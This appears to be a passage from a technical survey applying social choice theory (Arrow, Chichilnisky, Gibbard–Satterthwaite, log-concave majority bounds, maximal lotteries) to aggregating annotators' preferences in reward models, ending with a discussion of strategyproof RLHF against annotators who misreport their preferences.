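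Demange's own theorem avoids this weakness. It assumes that voters fall into a limited number of types, arranged as the points of a tree, and that whenever two types rank a pair the same way, every type on the path between them does too. With an odd number of voters, the majority ranking is then the ranking of one of the types. For example, suppose everyone submits either 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 or this ranking with one pair of neighbours swapped. At most one swap can have majority support, so the majority ranking is one of these four. The theorem suits voters who share a standard ranking and each depart from it in at most one way, but large disagreements among annotators are unlikely to fit this pattern.

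### The mean weights and the 63.2% bound

The average of the voters' weight vectors always exists and satisfies PO, but a minority with strong preferences can make it override a majority, even one of 90%. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) and *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) identify conditions that limit how large an overridden majority can be.

Majority rule needs some condition on the distribution of preferences, because without one even very large majorities can form cycles. Suppose ten candidates are at the ten standard unit vectors, and ten voters submit the ten rotations of one ranking, each starting with a different candidate. Then nine in ten voters prefer each candidate to the next one in the original ranking, and nine in ten prefer the last candidate to the first.

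Caplin and Nalebuff's mean voter theorem states that the mean voter's favourite outcome cannot lose under a rule that requires a 64% majority to defeat it. Similarly, in the linear model, if the voters' weights have a log-concave distribution and more than 1 − 1/e (about 63.2%) of voters prefer one candidate to another, the mean weight vector also ranks that candidate higher.

A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function. Examples include normal and exponential distributions, and uniform distributions over convex sets. A log-concave distribution has no separate clusters, and its tails are no heavier than those of an exponential distribution.

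The bound follows from Grünbaum's inequality, for which Fradelizi, Langharst and colleagues (2025), in *Grünbaum's inequality for Gaussian and convex probability measures*, give a short proof. Choose a pair that the mean vector ranks a ≻ b, and let T be a random voter's reward gap, ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩. Its mean m is the gap under the mean vector, so m is positive. T also has a log-concave distribution, by a theorem of András Prékopa. Let G(t) be the share of voters with a gap of at least t. For a log-concave distribution, ln G is concave, so Jensen's inequality gives

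ln G(m) ≥ E[ln G(T)].

G(T) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the right-hand side equals

∫₀¹ ln u du = −1.

At least 1/e of the voters, or 36.8%, therefore have a gap of m or more. Since m is positive, they all prefer a to b, so at most 63.2% prefer b.

No smaller bound covers all log-concave distributions. Suppose voters have weights (t, 1), where t follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the candidates are a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 0.99). Under the mean vector (1, 1), a scores 1 and b scores 0.99, so a ranks higher. But the 62.8% of voters with t below 0.99 prefer b, including the median voter, who has t ≈ 0.69.

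If the weights are uniform over a convex set of dimension n, Grünbaum's inequality guarantees that each side of any hyperplane through the mean has at least a share (n/(n + 1))ⁿ of the weight. *Grünbaum's inequality for sections* (Myroshnychenko, Stephen and Zhang, 2017) extends this classical result.

| Dimension of the set of weights | Largest majority the mean could override |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
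| 2 | 55.6% |
| 3 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 61.4% |
| No limit | 63.2% |

The guarantee is even stronger for symmetric distributions. For a normal distribution, the mean is also Grandmont's common median, so following the mean never overrides a majority. A result of Fradelizi and colleagues gives a bound of 57.5% for a normal distribution restricted to a convex region that contains half its probability. Heavier tails weaken the guarantee. The bound rises to 75% for one heavier-tailed class that they study, and there is no bound below 100% for the heaviest tails.

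### What a developer must know about the weights

To compute the mean, a developer needs the voters' weight vectors on a common scale, which rankings don't provide. The choice of scale matters even when the distribution is log-concave. In the exponential example, dividing each voter's weights by their sum leaves the rankings unchanged and gives another log-concave distribution, but the mean vector becomes about (0.40, 0.60), which puts b above a. Both answers are consistent with the 63.2% bound because the majority for b falls just short of it.

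Averaging avoids Arrow's theorem by using the size of each voter's reward gap between a and b to order them, so it violates IIA as Arrow defined it. It also violates PMC, since it can override a bare majority.

Voters' rankings, without their weights, are enough for the more modest aim of respecting every majority above 63.2%. If the log-concave assumption holds, the mean vector agrees with all of these majorities, so they cannot form a cycle and one feasible ranking respects them all. A developer can find such a ranking with a linear program like LCPO's that imposes these majorities instead of only the unanimous preferences. If the program has no solution, and the sample is large enough for its shares to match the population's, the assumption was wrong. Respecting these majorities is a weaker requirement than PMC on close pairs, but it still applies when the majority ranking is infeasible,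 a case in which PMC requires nothing.

Log-concavity is plausible for matters of degree, such as how much people value brevity. It is doubtful for contested moral or political questions, where annotators may form two groups with few people in between. Log-concavity would also be hard to check directly with hundreds of features and a few comparisons per person.

Work on elections suggests that the mean may perform better than in the worst case when candidates differ in only a few ways. Crès and Ünver (2005) study elections with n issues where, in the worst case, a platform is stable only if defeating it requires a majority of 1 − 1/n. If platforms vary along only a few ideological dimensions, linked to the issues at random, the mean voter's position almost surely becomes stable under simple majority rule as the number of issues grows. Language model responses may also vary mainly along a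 few dimensions, but there is no reason to expect these to be linked to people's concerns at random.

### Lotteries without transitivity

Majority voting on each pair satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity. The usual objection to dropping transitivity is that a cycle leaves no best candidate. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, answer this objection by adding lotteries over the candidates. In their model, a group always has a best lottery, even when its preferences are cyclic.

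In their example, 100 delegates choose among four budget proposals:

| Delegates | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 25 | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D |
| 20 | B ≻ A ≻ C ≻ D |
| 45 | C ≻ A ≻ D ≻ B |
| 10 | D ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A |

A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. Brandl and Brandt's rule compares lotteries by their expected pairwise votes, so it puts a maximal lottery first. Here that lottery gives A and B a probability of 1/6 each and C a probability of 2/3. Against B, for example, its average margin is

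(1/6) × 40 + (2/3) × (−10) = 0.

It ties with A and C in the same way and beats D by 65 votes. Because the delegates are dividing a budget, they can also treat the probabilities as shares and adopt a mixture of the three proposals.

Brandl and Brandt assume that voters may rank the proposals in any order. They prove that, with at least five candidates, this is the only anonymous rule that satisfies PO and IIA. Between two single candidates, it follows the majority.

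The result requires voters to prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give the better candidate when we draw once from each. For example, the 25 delegates with A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D must prefer a lottery with a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of C to getting B for certain. A linear voter who goes by average reward might prefer B. If the rewards of A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0, the lottery is worth 6.7 on average and B is worth 9. Brandl and Brandt show that if voters compare lotteries by average reward, anonymous aggregation with PO and IIA is again impossible, even without transitivity.

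Under the comparison they require, a person's preferences among lotteries can also form a cycle, even if that person ranks the candidates consistently. Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people's choices fit this pattern, so the comparison has some support as a description of behaviour. But it is a poor rule for safety decisions because it ignores how bad the worse outcome is.

A developer who adopts the rule must also give up the single parameter vector that scores new responses, because no reward function can represent a cyclic collective preference.

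## Continuous and strategy-proof rules for linear preferences

Arrow's theorem assumes IIA, but there are good reasons to let a reward model violate it. Two other impossibility theorems use different conditions instead. Graciela Chichilnisky's theorem requires continuity, which means that small changes in the voters' weights cause only small changes in the output. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem requires that no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences.

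### Chichilnisky's theorem

Chichilnisky's rules take each voter's weight vector and return a single weight vector. Only the direction of a vector affects the ranking, so we can scale every nonzero vector to length 1. With two features, each voter's vector is a point on a circle, with (1, 0) at 0° and (0, 1) at 90°. With more features, the vectors are points on a sphere.

Chichilnisky (1980), in *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences*, traced part of the difficulty of social choice to the shape of such spaces. With at least two voters and two features, no rule has all three of these properties:

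- Continuity: a small enough change in the voters' vectors changes the output as little as one likes.
- Anonymity: the output stays the same if voters exchange vectors.
- Unanimity: if all voters have the same vector, the rule returns it.

In *Is a continuous rational social aggregation impossible on continuum spaces?*, Huang (2008) sketches a proof for two voters and two features, based on counting how many times the output goes around the circle.

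1. Start with both voters at 0° and turn voter 1 once round the circle. The output moves without jumps and ends where it began, so it makes a whole number of turns, k, which may be zero or negative.
2. By anonymity, turning voter 2 once round also makes the output turn k times. Turning one voter after the other gives 2k turns.
3. Now turn both voters together. By unanimity the output moves with them, so it makes exactly one turn.
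4. Repeat this with voter 2 starting slightly later than voter 1, and lengthen the delay until voter 2 starts only when voter 1 has finished. The number of turns is whole for every delay, so it cannot change as the delay grows gradually.

Hence 2k = 1, which is impossible because k is a whole number. With n voters, the equation becomes nk = 1. For more features, Lauwers (1999), in *Topological Social Choice*, gives the same argument using the number of times the output covers the sphere.

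Averaging is the obvious rule to try. It adds the voters' unit vectors and scales the sum to length 1. It fails when two voters have opposite vectors, because the vectors cancel and the sum has no direction. Suppose voter 1 is at 0°. The output is at 89.5° if voter 2 is at 179°, but at 270.5° if voter 2 is at 181°, so a 2° change in one vector almost reverses the result. As voter 2's vector makes a full turn, the output rotates continuously through 180° and jumps the other 180° when the two vectors are opposite.

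### Restricting the weights or allowing indifference

Averaging works if all permitted vectors lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, as they do when all weights are positive. Some direction x then has a positive reward for every voter, and therefore under the sum, so the sum cannot be zero. With this restriction, the rule is continuous and anonymous and satisfies unanimity and PO.

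Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal proved in 1983 that, for a broad class of connected preference spaces, suitable rules exist for every number of voters exactly when the space is contractible, meaning it can shrink continuously to a point within itself. *On the Topological Social Choice Problem* (Weinberger, 2002) shows that, under a finiteness condition, the space must be contractible if such a rule exists for even one number of voters above one.

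A rule can satisfy all three of Chichilnisky's conditions and still violate PO. If no voter may have the direction 0°, the remaining directions form a contractible space, and averaging the voters' angles, measured between 0° and 360°, satisfies the conditions. But voters at 10° and 350° then get 180°, which gives (1, 0) a negative reward although both voters give it a positive one.

Another option is to let the output be total indifference, θ = 0, when the vectors cancel. Under the ordinary measure of distance, the output still jumps, since zero is at distance 1 from every point on the circle. Lauwers describes a proposal by Michel Le Breton and José Uriarte to change what counts as close, so that every preference is close to total indifference. Averaging is then continuous, but only because continuity is automatic at the points where the vectors cancel.

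Huang attributes the problem to discarding the length of the output vector. As voter 2 moves from 179° to 181°, the plain sum of the two vectors changes only from about (0.0002, 0.017) to (0.0002, −0.017). A reward model with such a short weight vector predicts that voters will split almost evenly on most pairs, both before and after the change. The jump appears only when a developer uses the ranking and ignores the size of the reward gaps.

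### Whether to require continuity

The case for continuity is that developers estimate weights from noisy comparisons, and a small error should not reverse the result. *Solving the social choice problem under equality constraints* (Crespo and Sánchez-Gabites, 2017) gives a similar reason, that people cannot distinguish options that are extremely close.

However, a rule may have jumps that rarely matter. Averaging two voters' vectors jumps only where the vectors are exactly opposite, which almost never happens when their directions are random and independent. If annotators are split into two opposed groups of equal size, it may also be reasonable for the result to change abruptly when one group gains a member, as it is in an election between two candidates.

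The theorem also does not apply to rules that take rankings from a finite list and return a ranking from that list, such as LCPO and linear Kemeny. Lauwers explains that rankings of a finite set are either equal or clearly different, so every rule on them counts as continuous. A rule that uses only rankings also cannot satisfy Chichilnisky's unanimity condition, for the same reason that it cannot guarantee PO in every direction. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) extends the topological approach to finite sets, but turning a rule on rankings into a continuous map requires an additional condition, face-monotonicity.

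If PMC applies to all directions, it conflicts with continuity even without anonymity. If there are three or more voters and all but one submit the same vector v, these voters form a majority, so PMC requires the output to be v whatever the remaining voter submits. The output therefore stays fixed as the remaining voter's vector makes a full turn. Since this holds for each voter, continuity implies that the output makes zero net turns when all the voters' vectors make a full turn together. But if the vectors are identical throughout, PMC requires the output to follow them and make one full turn, which is a contradiction.

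PO, by contrast, is compatible with continuity if we give up anonymity, and this does not require a dictator. Lauwers gives an example with two voters on the circle. Let D be the distance between their points, which is at most 2. The rule adds D times voter 1's vector to (2 − D) times voter 2's vector and scales the sum to length 1. Voter 1's influence grows with D, from almost none when the voters nearly agree to full control when they are opposite.

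Voter 1 can exploit this rule. If voter 1 is at 90° and voter 2 is at 0°, truthful reports give 67.5°. Voter 1 can get exactly 90° by reporting about 105°. Lauwers reports a general theorem that under every continuous rule with PO, exactly one voter can obtain any output no matter what the others submit.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that strategy-proofness usually requires a dictator, a fixed voter whose favourite always wins. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) states the theorem for rules that choose a single winner without randomising, when voters may have any ranking and at least three candidates can win.

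For a linear rule, we can take the winner to be the candidate it ranks first. The theorem applies directly whenever every ranking is feasible, as with a free triple. In that case we can also show without the theorem that PMC conflicts with strategy-proofness. Let voter 1 have the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c, voter 2 b ≻ c ≻ a and voter 3 c ≻ a ≻ b. Whichever candidate the rule puts first, the voter who likes that candidate least can gain by misreporting:

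| First if all are truthful | Voter who gains | False report | New majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | c ≻ b ≻ a | c ≻ a ≻ b |
| b | 3 | a ≻ c ≻ b | a ≻ b ≻ c |
| c | 1 | b ≻ a ≻ c | b ≻ c ≻ a |

PMC requires the rule to return the new majority ranking, which puts the misreporting voter's second choice first instead of their last choice. Majority consistency leads to the same conflict, since two of the three reports in each row rank the new winner first.

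The theorem does not assume PO. Campbell and Kelly (2014), in *Two Theorems on the Range of Strategy-proof Rules on a Restricted Domain*, complete a proof that there is still a dictator even if we consider only profiles in which no candidate is unanimously preferred to another, where every outcome satisfies PO.

### When some rankings are infeasible

Most sets of candidates make some rankings infeasible, which leaves voters fewer ways to misreport. A 2003 theorem by Navin Aswal and colleagues, restated in *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025), covers many of these cases. Two candidates are connected if one permitted ranking puts them first and second and another puts them second and first. Suppose we can list the candidates so that the first two are connected and each later one is connected to at least two earlier ones. Then every strategy-proof rule that elects a candidate whenever all voters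 rank it first is dictatorial.

In the linear model, we can leave out candidates that no weights put first, because a linear rule can never elect them. Two of the remaining candidates are connected exactly when an edge of the convex hull joins them. For any such edge, some θ ties its two ends above all other candidates, and a small change in θ can put either end first. Conversely, if a and b are connected, the line segment between the two weight vectors contains a point where a and b tie above the rest, so an edge joins them.

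The six outer candidates of the earlier seven-candidate example lie at the unit vectors and their negatives in three dimensions. Only 48 of their 720 rankings are feasible, but every pair is connected except the three pairs of opposites. Listing the plus candidates first and then the minus candidates therefore gives the required order, so strategy-proofness again requires a dictator.

Candidates at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), do not meet the condition, since each corner is connected only to its two neighbours. An odd number of voters can decide each feature separately by majority. If most voters have a positive weight on the first feature, the winner has 1 there, and otherwise −1. The second feature works the same way. A voter's reward is the sum of one part per feature, and their vote on a feature affects only that part, so lying never helps. All four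 candidates can win, and no voter is a dictator.

The same idea works for a cube with any number of features. *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Voting Rules for Separable Weak Orderings* (Ju, 2001) studies the related problem of deciding whether to include each of several public projects.

### How the assumptions differ from Arrow's

| | Arrow | Chichilnisky | Gibbard–Satterthwaite |
|---|---|---|---|
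| Voters submit | rankings | weight vectors | rankings |
| The rule returns | a ranking | a weight vector | one winner |
| Condition across profiles | IIA | continuity | strategy-proofness |
| Condition on the range of results | PO | returns a vector that all voters share | at least three candidates can win |
| What the theorem rules out | rules without a dictator | equal treatment of voters | rules without a dictator |

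The theorems of Arrow, of Gibbard and Satterthwaite, and of Chichilnisky apply to different linear problems. When there are two features with positive weights, preferences are single-crossing, and following the median voter avoids all three impossibility results if the number of voters is odd. When the candidates are the three unit vectors and weights are positive, all six rankings are feasible, so the theorems of Arrow and of Gibbard and Satterthwaite apply, but averaging satisfies Chichilnisky's conditions. When the candidates are the corners of a square and weights are unrestricted, Arrow's and Chichilnisky's theorems apply, but voting on each feature is strategy-proof.

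There is nevertheless a close mathematical connection. Yuliy Baryshnikov represented rankings as a geometric shape. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) describes this shape for three candidates. Each pairwise preference, such as a above b, is a corner, and each ranking is a triangle whose corners are its three pairwise preferences. The six triangles form a ring, and the two missing triangles that would cap its open ends are the two possible majority cycles. IIA makes a rule act as a continuous map between such shapes, so it plays the same role as continuity in Chichilnisky's theorem. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) extends this approach to strategy-proof rules.

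### Misreporting in human feedback

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to annotators who want to influence a language model. Each of k annotators has a reward that is linear in known features, with a weight vector of bounded length. Each answers n fixed comparisons, with random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and can answer as if they had different weights. Annotators care about their expected reward from the final policy, and the developer wants to maximise the average of these expected rewards.

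Suppose one annotator has weights (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), and the model can give response a, with features (1/2, 1/2), or b, with features (3/4, 0). A developer who maximises average reward chooses a, which gives both annotators 1/2. If the first annotator instead reports (1, −1), b has the higher reported average, so the first annotator gets 3/4 and the second gets 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that a single annotator can reduce average reward almost to zero by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

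Preventing such manipulation lowers the average reward a method can guarantee. In the worst case, a strategy-proof method with k annotators falls at least (k − 1)/k short of the optimal average reward, which is about 1, and so achieves at most 1/k of the optimum. The proof represents the responses as unit vectors, so that annotators can have any ranking, and gives each annotator a reward of 1 for their favourite response, slightly less for the second and almost nothing for the others. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic method must follow a dictator or choose between only two responses. Suppose the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and everyone else's favourite is the dictator's second choice. Ten annotators then get an average reward of 0.1 instead of about 1.

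Randomising does not improve the bound, because Gibbard showed that strategy-proof random rules are mixtures of equally limited rules. The bound is also the best possible when no reward is negative. Random dictatorship gives each annotator their highest reward with probability at least 1/k, so it achieves at least 1/k of the optimum.

#### The median rule

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this bound by assuming that the average feature vectors the model can produce fill a box, such as all vectors with entries between −1 and 1. The best policy for any θ then sets each feature to its highest or lowest value, depending on the sign of its weight. As with the cube, majority voting on each feature is therefore strategy-proof. The assumption is strong, since a model usually cannot maximise detail and brevity at the same time.

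Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works in four steps:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry weight vector to each annotator's answers separately.
2. Surround each estimate with a region that probably contains the weights the annotator reported.
3. Take one vector from each region and compute the median of each weight, for every possible choice of vectors.
4. Choose the policy whose lowest expected reward over all these medians is highest.

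The method is strategy-proof when the reported weights are known exactly. When they are estimated from n comparisons, an annotator can gain at most order κ√(d/n) by lying, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. Halving this bound takes four times as many comparisons. The factor κ is small if the annotator's comparisons cover everything that any policy could do.

Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the loss in average reward when k annotators each make n comparisons. The bound has two terms. The first is of order √(d/k), and the second is of order k√(d/n), multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the data cover the best policy. If the number of annotators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant.

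The first term relies on a lemma that the median of many annotators' weights is close to their mean. The lemma holds for symmetric distributions but fails for skewed ones, which its statement also covers. Suppose the annotators are split equally among the weight vectors (1, 1, −3), (1, −3, 1) and (−3, 1, 1). Two thirds of them give each feature a weight of 1, so the median is (1, 1, 1), while the mean is (−1/3, −1/3, −1/3). The median rule sets every feature to 1, which gives every annotator a reward of −1. Setting every feature to −1 would give every annotator a reward of 1. The median rule therefore violates PO, and adding annotators in the same proportions does not reduce the loss.
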